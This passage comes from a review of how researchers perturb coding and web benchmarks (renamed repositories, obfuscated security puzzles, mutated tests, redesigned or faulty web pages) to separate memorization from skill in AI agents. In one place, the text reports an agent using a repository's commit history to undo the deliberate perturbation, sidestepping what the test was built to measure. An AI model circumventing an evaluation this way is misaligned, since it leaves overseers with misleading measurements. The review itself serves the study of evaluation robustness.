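The researchers tested nine models released between June and December 2025. They ran four of these again with a high-reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. In each run, an agent could submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

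| Version of the code | Solve rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9% |
| Conditionals inserted | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 91.9–96.8% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5% |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |
| Renamed, then all four combined | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1% |
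| Outside obfuscator alone | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% |

Renaming alone made almost no difference. The drops from the four kinds of insertion, each applied separately, add up to 17.1 percentage points. The combined version lowered performance by 34.0 points, twice as much, even though it has fewer insertions of each kind. Renaming appeared to matter when the code was already cluttered, lowering performance by another 8.3 points, but the two intervals overlap.

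These averages understate the effect on most of the puzzles. Three of the 16 only require the agent to run a supplied script, and agents solved them easily in every version. If we assume agents always solved those three, the solve rate on the other 13 was about 45% after renaming and combined insertions, and only 12% under the obfuscator. Honarvar and colleagues suggest leaving puzzles like these three out of evaluations, because they are too easy to reveal differences between current models.

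The high-reasoning setting made little difference overall. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and hardly affected Kimi K2.

### Harder tasks or brittle agents?

An agent may fail on a variant because it is brittle, meaning that a change that shouldn't matter makes it fail, or because the variant is harder and would take anyone more work. The researchers favour the second explanation for their results. Of all failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% after three wrong flags and 1% at a limit on the number of messages, so agents rarely misread the code and submitted a confident wrong answer.

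Their use of tools supports the same conclusion. Across all runs, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original puzzles, 4,535 after renaming and 8,776 after the combined insertions. Much of the increase came from commands that search a file or display selected lines. This is a sensible way to read code full of padding, and a human expert would probably do the same.

The 97.9% figure mostly describes the obfuscated versions, which we estimate from the published solve rates account for about 85% of all failures. But on the remaining versions, more than four in five failures also ended at the token limit, even if we assume that every failure of another kind occurred there.

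Running out of tokens doesn't rule out brittleness, though, because an agent that goes in circles reaches the same limit as one that makes steady progress. The researchers compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 on the same obfuscated puzzle. In both, the model quickly recognized what it was looking at and wrote a suitable script. One script worked, and the model solved the puzzle relatively easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model tried several ineffective alternatives before it produced a correct script. By then it had too few tokens left, so this attempt failed because of a small error and a poor recovery, even though the puzzle was no harder.

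A larger budget, such as a million tokens, would help show whether the transformations mainly added work or left the agents stuck. Solve rates would recover in the first case and stay low in the second. The researchers didn't test this because of the cost, so the safest reading is that combined insertions greatly reduce what these agents can do within 200,000 tokens. For the obfuscator, difficulty is the more natural explanation, since obfuscators are designed to make code hard to read.

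Renaming had a small effect here, unlike on SWE-bench, where new names lowered agents' scores by six or seven points. One likely reason is that an agent can often read all of a puzzle's code, but in a large repository it relies on names to decide which files to open. The puzzles were also easy for these models from the start, and a solve rate of 98% could hide a weakness.

The results also provide little evidence about memorization. The transformations preserve the program's behaviour, so they presumably preserve the flag too. A model that had memorized the flag could therefore submit it for any version, but the low scores under the obfuscator suggest that this rarely happened. A model could still have remembered the general strategy, which is the same in all 24 versions.

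### Mutating tests and running them for new answers

A language model that changes the numbers in a task may get the new answer wrong. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, avoid this by using the model to write the variant but taking the answer from the code itself.

Their benchmark, RepoReason, tests whether an agent can work out what the code in a repository does. The agent sees a unit test with one expected value blanked out. It can search and read the repository but can't edit it, and it has to supply the missing value. Many of the original tests are public and probably appear in training data, so the generator changes them:

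1. A teacher model, GPT-5.2, rewrites the test. It renames variables, rearranges the code and changes constants and inputs. In place of each expected value, it adds an instruction to print the actual one.
2. The generator runs the rewritten test and records what it prints.
3. The teacher turns the recorded values into new expected values, written in the style of the original test.
4. The generator runs the finished test and confirms that it passes and still calls the same library functions. After a failure, the process starts again, up to a limit of three attempts.

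One test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original solves 2 sin x − cos x = 0 and expects arctan(1/2). The teacher changed the equation to 3 sin x − 2 cos x = 0, and running the code gave arctan(2/3). The teacher never had to solve the equation, so it couldn't introduce a mathematical error. A model that recalls the published answer will be wrong.

This works only if the code gives the same result every time. Li and colleagues therefore filter out tests that depend on random numbers or the current time, and values that contain memory addresses. They also exclude questions with more than one right answer, such as a check that a number is greater than ten.

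The expected values came from running the same code, so the final run in step 4 will pass unless the teacher copied a value incorrectly or the output varies between runs. It can't show that the variant is as difficult as the original. Requiring the same function calls only partly solves this, because one call may take far more steps with a different input. In GSM-Symbolic, larger numbers made some of the new questions harder, and the same could happen here.

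On 2,492 tasks from seven repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.0%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 61.0%, GPT-5.2 56.9%, Kimi-K2 54.7% and Qwen3-Coder 50.6%. GPT-5.2, which wrote the variants, came third, so writing them doesn't seem to have helped it much.

The researchers measured the effect of the changes only for the DeepSeek model, which scored 73.15% on the original tests and 60.96% on the variants. It passed the original but failed the variant in 10.71% of cases, which they call a memorization rate. These figures can't all describe the same pairs of tasks. If they did, the score could drop by at most 10.71 points, because only tasks that the model passed in their original form and failed as variants can lower it, but it dropped by 12.19. The two scores probably cover different sets of tasks, so some of the drop may reflect the choice of tasks.

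Even a consistent figure would overstate memorization, because it would also count tasks whose variants were harder and tasks whose variants the model failed by chance. The share of tasks that the model failed in their original form but passed as variants would give a rough idea of how much of the figure is due to chance.

### Checks before a variant enters the benchmark

Whichever method produced the variants, a designer should carry out three checks before running the agents under test.

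1. The reference solution still works. A known solution, adjusted for any new names or values, should pass the grader, which proves that the variant is solvable. Honarvar and colleagues confirm this for the versions that their tool generates. The check won't expose a grader that rejects other valid solutions, so it helps to try a second route as well.
2. The unsolved task still fails. If the grader passes the starting state before any agent has touched it, the change has either completed the task or broken the grader. Rewriting code can even repair a bug by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a reordered or rewritten repository only if the tests for the bug still fail and the tests that passed before still pass.
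3. A person reads a random sample. Chen and colleagues had reviewers read 100 variants for each type of change, and the reviewers confirmed that the task and the available information were equivalent to the original. A clean sample of 100 still leaves room for a fault rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, which matters if the drop in score is only a few points.

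## Coding benchmarks: renaming, reordering and rewriting the repository

The Django variant described earlier came from SchrodingerRepo, a tool that Chen and colleagues built to alter repositories that agents already know. It changes the bug report, the names, the order of the code and the code itself. The researchers measured the effect of each change separately and of all of them together. A seed selects the variant, so each run can give an agent the same bug in a different-looking repository.

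### How SchrodingerRepo builds a variant

At Level 1, a language model rewrites the bug report, changing the order and wording and dropping identifiers that a developer wouldn't need. The model and engineer checks described in the previous section then restore any essential details that were lost.

Level 2 replaces names and file paths. A program collects the repository's own names from its syntax trees, leaving out those of Python and outside libraries. It splits each name into words and swaps each word for another, consistently across the repository. Django's QuerySet, the class that fetches records from a database, becomes LedgerSuite, and other names that contain "Query" can then contain "Ledger" too. Capital letters and underscores stay where they were, so class names are still recognizable as class names. The two-way translator converts whatever passes between the files and the agent,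 so the files themselves don't change at this level.

Level 3 reorders definitions within a file. Python runs a file from top to bottom, so some definitions have to come before others. Suppose a file contains a class Field, a class CharField that extends it, and an unrelated function clean. The tool builds a dependency graph with an arrow from Field to CharField, because Python needs Field to create CharField. It then picks a random order that is consistent with every arrow, known as a random topological sort. In this example, Field must precede CharField, but clean can go first, last or in the middle, which gives three possible orders. Statements that aren't definitions stay put, and no definition moves past them.

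At Level 4, a model finds the code that the reference repair changes and rewrites it so that it behaves the same way and still contains the bug.

Levels 3 and 4 alter real files, so they could break the repository or fix the bug by accident. As mentioned earlier, the tool keeps such a variant V only if the tests that passed before still pass and the bug's own tests still fail:

Pass_to_Pass(V) = 1 and Fail_to_Pass(V) = 0.

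This condition doesn't rule out a rewrite that damages the buggy feature in some new way, because that rewrite would also fail the bug's tests. The agent would then have two faults to repair.

When the agent finishes, the tool compares the final files with the originals. It ignores the text of any patch the agent wrote, since that may contain invented names and line numbers that don't match the original. If b is a file's original content and r′ its final content, the submission is the set of differences Diff(b, r′) for every file that changed. The submission therefore includes any reordering or rewriting from Levels 3 and 4 as well as the agent's repair, which does no harm if those changes preserve behaviour. The benchmark's usual grader then tests the submission on the original repository.

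### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues ran four models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold in which the model acts by running shell commands. They made three variants of each task with different seeds and averaged the results.

| Version | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Level 1, bug report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
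| Level 2, names and paths | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Level 3, order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Level 4, code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

With all four levels applied, the models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change for each of the three models tested on the levels separately. It lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels together.

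The separate drops also add up to more than the combined drop. They total 11.6 points for DeepSeek, whose combined drop was 6.0, and 10.2 for GPT 5.1, whose combined drop was 8.4. The changes seem to overlap, perhaps because they make the agent fail many of the same tasks. In Evolve-CTF, the set of rewritten security puzzles, the combination of insertions did, by contrast, twice the damage of its parts. The researchers conclude that agents benefit from familiarity at several levels of presentation, not only from familiar names. The clearest support comes from GPT-5.4-mini, whose drop grew from 6.4 points with renaming alone to 11.2 with all the changes combined.

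The six-point drop in score was small compared with the increase in actions and tokens. Agents took 62% to 116% more actions per task and used 136% to 255% more input tokens. DeepSeek went from 46 actions to 100, and from about 1.0 million input tokens to 3.7 million, which would mean a much larger bill for a company paying for those tokens.

Most of the extra work was exploration, meaning moving around the repository, searching it, reading files and running small probes to see what code does. Exploration made up 83.6% of DeepSeek's additional actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's. These percentages need to be compared with each agent's share of exploration in the canonical repository, because an agent that already spent four-fifths of its actions exploring would produce the same figure by doing proportionally more of everything. DeepSeek ran many probes, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly searched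 and read.

In the original repository for the Django task, the agent searched for the pattern in the bug report, `get_.*_display`, and immediately found the right file. There it identified the bug, which was that Django installed its generated method without checking for an existing one. In the variant, the agent listed directories, searched source and test files for anything related to display, and eventually opened a file under `storage_engine/object_models/entries` that contained the faulty code under its new name. It then read tests and configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug before submitting the same patch. Some of the 180 extra actions went into finding the code, and others into confirming that it was the right code.

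Chen and colleagues propose a trade-off in which agents that explore more have smaller drops in performance. DeepSeek, which had the longest runs of the three models tested on the full benchmark, had the smallest drop. Gemini is an exception, because it took 51 actions per task even in the canonical repositories, slightly more than DeepSeek, but had the largest drop of all.

### Questions about code, and newer bugs

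The same changes affect agents that only answer questions. The test used 144 questions about three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark on how repositories work. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and renaming alone accounted for 3.95 of the 4.64 points lost. DeepSeek's average fell only from 72.97 to 72.42, but it took 43% more actions. Reordering and rewriting had less effect on both models than in bug repair, probably because answering questions doesn't require editing code or running tests.

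On the 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the pass rate stayed at 17.27%. Applying all four levels of perturbation together raised the number of actions by 8% on these tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified, and input tokens by 22%, compared with 255%. This difference is consistent with a loss of familiarity on SWE-bench Verified, but it could also arise if the SWE-rebench repositories are smaller or simpler.

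### Weak points in the construction

To save computing time, the researchers applied Levels 3 and 4 only to files or code that the reference repair touches, whereas renaming covers the whole repository. Because the levels differ in how much code they change as well as in the kind of change, the table doesn't establish that order and style generally matter less than names. Reordering the whole repository might lower an agent's performance more. Limiting the changes to these files could also reveal where the repair belongs, if an agent can see which files have recently changed.

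The translator may itself cause failures. If it works on whole words, as the mapping does, an agent that searches for "Ledg" will find nothing in a file that actually contains "Query", even if it has just seen LedgerSuite there. The invented names are also ordinary English words with the wrong associations. For example, "ledger" suggests accounting. Either problem would lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. The steady pass rate on the newer tasks suggests that such failures aren't common, but a direct count of failed translations would be better evidence.

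A variant can also understate how much an agent relies on recall if it doesn't block the original names. The agent's commands run on the original repository, so a real Django name that the model types from memory would presumably still work. The tool-renaming wrapper described in an earlier section returns an error when the model uses an original name.

Gemini's 14.4-point drop isn't directly comparable with the others. To limit costs, Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in their recall experiment. If memorization causes the drop, this selection makes it larger. The models run on all 500 tasks dropped by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

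The recall experiment also has limits. Each model received the task's identifier and a few broad facts from the bug report, and experts sorted its output into four grades: no recall, file names, the logic of the repair, and actual lines of the patch or tests. An identifier such as django__django-11999 names the project and points to one specific repair, which is a stronger cue than most agents get. A model that knows Django well could also work out the likely file from a bug report without having seen the repair. Recall of actual patch lines, which the experts found on more than 18% of tasks, is much harder to explain that way.

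All the code is Python, and the agents worked only from the command line. An agent with a code editor's "go to definition" function might depend less on names, but the translator would have to cover that tool too.

### Why names matter in a repository and hardly at all in a short puzzle

Renaming had little effect in Evolve-CTF, probably because the puzzles were short and agents already solved nearly all of them. In one puzzle, the agent only has to disable a call to sys.exit, which renaming leaves unchanged because it is part of Python.

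Agents often open very few files in a large repository. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that GPT-5 opened in the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved. It opened one file in 53.8% of those tasks and no more than three in 88.0%. An agent that opens a single file in a project the size of Django must have picked it from its name, a keyword search or memory, and renaming interferes with all three.

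Evolve-CTF's results are consistent with this. Honarvar and colleagues also made versions in which they changed the names in the original code before inserting extra code. The solve rate was lower than with the same kind of insertion alone, by 4.1 points for conditional statements, 4.9 for functions and 7.3 for loops. Each gap is uncertain on its own, but names seem to become useful once there is extra code to search through.

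Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) tested the search step directly in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*. For each of 193 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, they asked systems to name a file that the reference repair changes. In the variant, they replaced file and folder names with meaningless codes and left the files' contents unchanged.

| System | Model | Correct file, original paths | Correct file, coded paths |
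|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with search and reading tools | gpt-6.1-sol | 188 of 193 | 188 of 193 |
| Agent with search and reading tools | GPT-4.1-mini | 142 of 193 | 92 of 193 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 143 of 193 | 131 of 193 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 135 of 193 | 0 of 193 |

Two published scaffolds, Moatless and Agentless, both ran GPT-4o, but under renaming Moatless lost 6 points and Agentless lost 70. Agentless narrows down the repository's file tree before it reads any code, so renaming removed the information it needed for that first step. Moatless relies more on searching the code itself. The difference in losses comes from the scaffold and not from what GPT-4o has memorized. A large drop under renaming can therefore reflect the design of the software around the model.

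The result for gpt-6.1-sol suggests that stronger models may handle renaming much better than the small or older models tested on SchrodingerRepo. However, gpt-6.1-sol had a milder test, because it could still search for function and class names and only had to find the file. Its score of 97% correct was also close to the maximum.

Models with similar scores on the original benchmark can also rely on very different information. Chen, Lao and colleagues trained two versions of a model to rank files by relevance to a bug report. One received each file's path and opening lines, and the other received only the path. With the original paths, they ranked a correct file first 57.0% and 55.7% of the time, respectively. With coded paths, the version that received the opening lines scored 39.7% and the path-only version scored 0.3%.

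The file renames that developers actually make have a smaller effect. The researchers found 862 bug reports for which the relevant file had once had another name, and showed the code-reading model the oldest name on record. Its score for ranking the right file first fell by 3.5 points. Variants that rename everything are therefore a poor guide to how much an ordinary reorganization would lower a model's score, though they may still help detect memorization.

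Names also help a model recall what it knows about a library. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, asked models to update an application from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The models had no tools and could not see the application's files, so they had to rely largely on memory. In 32 of 36 trials, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed the library's functions and classes, models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials across seven model families. The tests that still passed mostly concerned general application wiring, while those that failed required knowledge of Pydantic's own rules.

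Models can also use old names in place of new ones. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed only some of the library's names, the models used 30% of the new names correctly when five were changed and 18% when ten were changed. They often mixed old and new names in one file.

An agent that can read the repository should be able to correct such errors, but the study includes too few runs with tools to show whether it does. On a version of the task with padded source files, Claude Code succeeded in one of six runs with real names and none of three with new names. OpenAI's Codex succeeded in two of six runs with real names and two of three with new names.

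### Rewriting code but leaving its names alone

If renaming causes most of the drop in performance, agents should cope fairly well with code that looks strange but keeps its names. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this most carefully, in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They wrote 14 small rewrites, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement, splitting a piece of text in two or adding code that never runs. Only one rewrite changes existing names, and it changes only those of local variables. To build a variant, their generator picks three of the 14 at random and applies each to the files in the reference repair and a random selection of others. It changes 70% of the places in those files where the rewrite fits.

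Two of the rewrites add decoys, which are unused methods or pieces of text containing a term from the bug report. A search for the term then also finds dead code. The model under test chooses the terms, so different models are tested on slightly different variants.

The study covers 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, with four models and two scaffolds. For each task, every pairing of model and scaffold made 20 attempts at the original and one attempt at each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. This many repeats can separate a small effect from chance on these 54 tasks.

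Average success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 6 of them the fall was statistically significant. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and about two-thirds of it came from three tasks. These effects are modest and broadly in line with the falls of 0.8 to 3.4 points under SchrodingerRepo's reordering and rewriting levels. Spending rose more consistently, by up to 23% on SWE-bench Verified.

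No model was reliably the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold but 5.2 with OpenCode. Testing only one scaffold would have changed the ranking of models by robustness.

In one failure that Mahmud and colleagues read through, a search led Opus to several decoys. In another, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, blamed an oddly split piece of text, and submitted its incorrect repair without trying again. MiniMax M2.5 looked at the repository's commit history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and undid the perturbation by restoring the earlier version. Agents did this so often when decoys were widespread that the researchers limited decoys to ten files per term. Removing the original version from the history would be more dependable, and would also stop agents from using the history to find the files that matter.

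Messier code doesn't necessarily lower scores. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made clean and messy versions of six Java and Python repositories and wrote 33 new tasks for them. For some pairs, AI agents degraded clean code by duplicating logic and merging helper functions into long methods. For others, they cleaned up messy code. Across 660 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pass rate was about the same on the clean and messy versions. On the clean versions, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

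Three of the six repositories were private, so memory of public code can't explain the results there. The authors work for SonarSource, which sells software for finding untidy code. The lower token use suits the company, though the unchanged pass rate does not. They also discarded 9.7% of runs because a measurement lay more than 50% from the median. This rule excludes very long runs, which is where messy code might cause problems.

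### Variants that add real work

Li, Zhang and colleagues went in the opposite direction and designed RepoMirage to make agents look at more of the repository. They changed each SWE-bench Verified task in three ways:

1. Imports of outside modules in the file to be repaired pass through a chain of four extra files, so the import line no longer shows where a function comes from.
2. The file itself gets a new name. A folder with the old name forwards requests to it, and near-identical decoys that never run sit beside it.
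3. Constants move out of the code into separate data files.

Across eight models, the average score fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop, from 75.2% to 63.2%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 38.4% to 18.2%. The average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

The researchers interpret this as a weakness in reasoning across files. But unlike consistent renaming, these changes make more work for any reader. A developer would also have to follow the chain, compare the decoys and look up the constants. The drop reflects both that added difficulty and any brittleness in the agents, and the design can't separate the two.

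A further experiment suggests that unfamiliarity with the arrangement matters a lot. The researchers built new tasks from the same altered repositories, including one in which the agent must restore missing links in the import chains. GPT-5 solved 11% of these unaided. With a note that explained the general scheme but didn't say which file to edit, it solved 82%.

RepoMirage improves on SchrodingerRepo in one respect, its check that a variant is solvable. It applies the reference repair first, then makes its changes and confirms that the bug's tests pass. A change that introduced a second fault in the same feature would probably fail this check. The same check can't be used directly on SchrodingerRepo's Level 4, because the reference repair may no longer fit code that a model has rewritten.

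All of these checks depend on the quality of the benchmark's tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, which lower the scores of several leading agents by 11 to 17 percentage points. One agent running Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. Many faulty repairs evidently pass the original tests, so a rewritten repository whose behaviour has changed could pass them too.

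## Web benchmarks: changing layout, page structure and page behaviour

While coding agents navigate by file and function names, web agents rely on the labels, positions and underlying code of buttons, links and forms. A redesign can change any of these without changing what the site does. How much a change affects an agent depends on the form in which the agent receives the page.

### What a web agent sees

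Most web agents receive a page in one or more of three forms. A screenshot shows the visible part of the page, and the agent replies with the coordinates to click. Some scaffolds draw numbered boxes over the buttons and links, so the agent can give a number instead. HTML is the page's source code, which includes attributes that users never see, such as an element's "id" or "class". The accessibility tree is a condensed outline that browsers build for screen readers, listing elements by role and label, such as a button called "Add to cart".

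Suppose a shop replaces its "Add to cart" button with a small icon at the bottom of the page. The screenshot changes a lot, but the accessibility tree may hardly change if the developers keep the old label for screen readers. Renaming only the button's id changes the HTML but not the screenshot.

Real redesigns usually combine several of these kinds of change. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares the same project page in three releases of GitLab, a code-hosting platform. In release 15.7, users open the history of changes by clicking the number of commits. Releases 16.11 and 18.9 have a History button instead, but its position and the underlying code differ between the two.

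Changing even one control can change what an agent has to do. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) presents the same train-booking task with either a pop-up calendar or a plain date field. The agent can click the day in the calendar, but with the plain field it has to convert "4 October 2026" into the required numeric format. Both controls record the same event when the agent sets the date, so the grader needs no adjustment. The researchers made 87 variants of 25 tasks, with 82 variants changing exactly one control, but they have not published separate scores for originals and variants.

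### Where to intervene

| Place | Method | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end code | Rewrite the code that builds the pages | New layout or date picker | A feature disappears by accident |
| Page attributes | Edit the page as it loads in the browser | Shuffled ids and classes | Styles or scripts stop working |
| Network | Send traffic through a proxy, a program between browser and site | Error page or delay | The page and the site's database disagree |
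| Site's data | Edit the stored records before the run | New price or similar product | The stored answer becomes wrong |

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) recommend simulating each fault where the real one would occur. For instance, a server error should come from the network, because an imitation inside the page lacks realistic timing. They also require that the agent can detect each change and work around it with a limited number of extra actions.

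### Shuffling page attributes on WebArena

Shuffling HTML attributes is among the mildest changes. In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly rearranged the id, class and "data" attributes of WebArena pages each time a page loaded. They tested three agents that save successful routines, such as filtering a product list, and reuse them in later tasks. All three used the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

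| Agent | Clean | Attributes shuffled | Same tasks a week later, no shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| SkillRL | 31.6% | 27.6% | 28.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7% | 40.6% | 41.4% |

Shuffling lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.4 points, but repeating the tasks a week later without shuffling lowered them by 1.3 to 2.7, more than half as much in each case. Some of the remaining difference of 0.8 to 1.8 points may be chance, because each figure comes from three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.0.

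He and colleagues attribute SCAFFOLD's smaller loss to the way it stores routines. SCAFFOLD describes an element by its role, such as "the search input", whereas a routine that stores the element's id fails once the id changes. This explanation is plausible, but the attributes aren't always as unimportant as the researchers assume, because stylesheets use classes to control a page's appearance and scripts often use ids to find elements. Unless the shuffling tool updates these references, it may also damage the page.

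### Six designs for the same site

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) changed the whole interface. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs modelled on different periods of the web. The shop takes its software and roughly 1.18 million products from WebShop, an older benchmark, and its sixth design is WebShop's own interface. Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 new goals and kept the goals and data the same across designs.

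The early designs have awkward features, such as a search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 imitates the modern web, including its pop-up advertisements. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every version.

The same model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, responded very differently to the designs depending on what it received:

| Input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
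|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

The model scored highest on the oldest design when given HTML but lowest on it when given screenshots, probably because old pages have simple code but are hard to navigate visually.

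Ishmam and Marino conclude that vision-based agents are more vulnerable to redesigns. Their results for the two Qwen vision models support this, but their results for Gemma-3 12B hardly do. Gemma's scores on its best and worst versions differed by 7.4 points with numbered screenshots, 7.2 with HTML, 6.5 with the accessibility tree and only 2.6 with plain screenshots. The test set has 103 goals, so each goal is worth about one point, and small differences between versions mean little.

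The researchers also trained models on particular designs. To collect examples, people refined a plan for each training goal using only one version of the site. A stronger agent then carried out each plan in every version, which produced 757 successful runs. The smaller models learned to imitate its actions and its written reasoning, plans and notes.

These are the scores for Qwen-3 4B, a text model that reads the accessibility tree:

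| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| v1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| v5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 alone raised the model's score on that version by one point but roughly halved its score on version 5, whose design was unfamiliar. Training on five versions raised its score on the unseen sixth version from 23.0% to 29.7%.

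However, training on five versions also supplies about five times as many examples as training on one. Ishmam and Marino found that scores under their training method kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so part of the gain may come from volume rather than variety. A comparison with equal numbers of examples would separate the two. Volume doesn't explain why training on one version lowered scores on others, though.

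These models are small, and even after training on all six versions, Qwen-3 4B averaged only 37.7%. The size of the losses may not carry over to leading agents.

### When a single click stops working

*StressWeb* tests how agents handle changes in a page's behaviour as well as its appearance and markup. Its designers first specified 149 tasks, then used an automated pipeline to build ten sites that support them, and had people check the sites. Agents are scored on the share of checkpoints they pass, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so they can get partial credit for an unfinished task.

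| Condition | Change | Average of eight models | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 54% | – |
| Markup noise | Split text, hidden elements, altered attributes | 50% | 4 |
| Visual distortion | Rotated, resized or shifted elements | 46% | 8 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46% | 8 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43% | 11 |
| Double click, with notice | Some controls need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 23 |
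| Double click, no notice | A single click only selects the control | 26% | 28 |

Markup noise lowered scores about as much as shuffled attributes did on WebArena, though the two scores measure different things. Requiring a double click without telling the agents lowered scores seven times as much as markup noise did. When a single click failed, agents often kept repeating it.

Telling the agents about the rule restored only part of their lost performance. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 55.0% to 28.9% when it wasn't told the rule and to 39.0% when it was. GPT-5.2's fell from 55.5% to 23.4% without being told and to 29.0% with. Many agents failed to apply the rule even after reading it, so discovering it wasn't their only difficulty.

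The 100-step limit probably made the drop larger. Without the notice, the models averaged 82 to 98 steps per task, compared with 49 to 80 in the clean condition, so many runs must have reached the limit.

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean tasks and 7.7 with the unannounced double click, so they usually worked out the rule after one failed click. The tasks therefore remained easy for skilled people, but the students serve as an upper bound in the benchmark, and their perfect score isn't evidence of how ordinary users would do.

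### WAREX: injecting faults through a proxy

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested existing benchmarks without changing their sites or the agents' code. Their proxy works as follows:

1. The agent's browser requests a page, and the request goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy decrypts the request, which it can do because the test machine trusts its certificate, and forwards it to the site.
3. A script checks whether the request matches a rule, such as the first visit to a certain address.
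4. If it does, the proxy delays the response, replaces it with an error page or adds a pop-up. Otherwise, the agent receives the normal page.

This method works even on sites the researchers don't control. They applied it to 660 WebArena tasks, leaving out those that use maps, and to all 112 tasks of REAL, which uses replicas of popular sites. They also ran WebVoyager's 643 tasks, which use live sites such as Amazon and Wikipedia. Each benchmark had its own scaffold, but the model was always GPT-4o.

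A network error caused a ten-second delay and an error page, while a server error returned the standard code 500. In another condition, the researchers told the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error instead of going to Google.

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
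| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The network error lowered the WebArena score by 8.7 points, a relative drop of 70% because the clean score was low. Agents mostly gave up, and the average run ended after about 3 steps instead of 13, often with a report that the task was impossible.

On WebVoyager, the instruction to refresh restored almost the entire score, so the error there was easy to overcome. On WebArena, it recovered about 40% of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors. It didn't help with network errors on REAL, where the agent solved five tasks without it and four with it. The average run there grew from 6 steps to 19, which suggests that the agent stopped giving up but still couldn't finish.

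Since the model was the same throughout, these differences must come from the scaffolds, sites and tasks. For example, WebVoyager's scaffold sends the agent to Google after an error. This gave the agent another way to continue after a server error, but not when the network appeared to be down.

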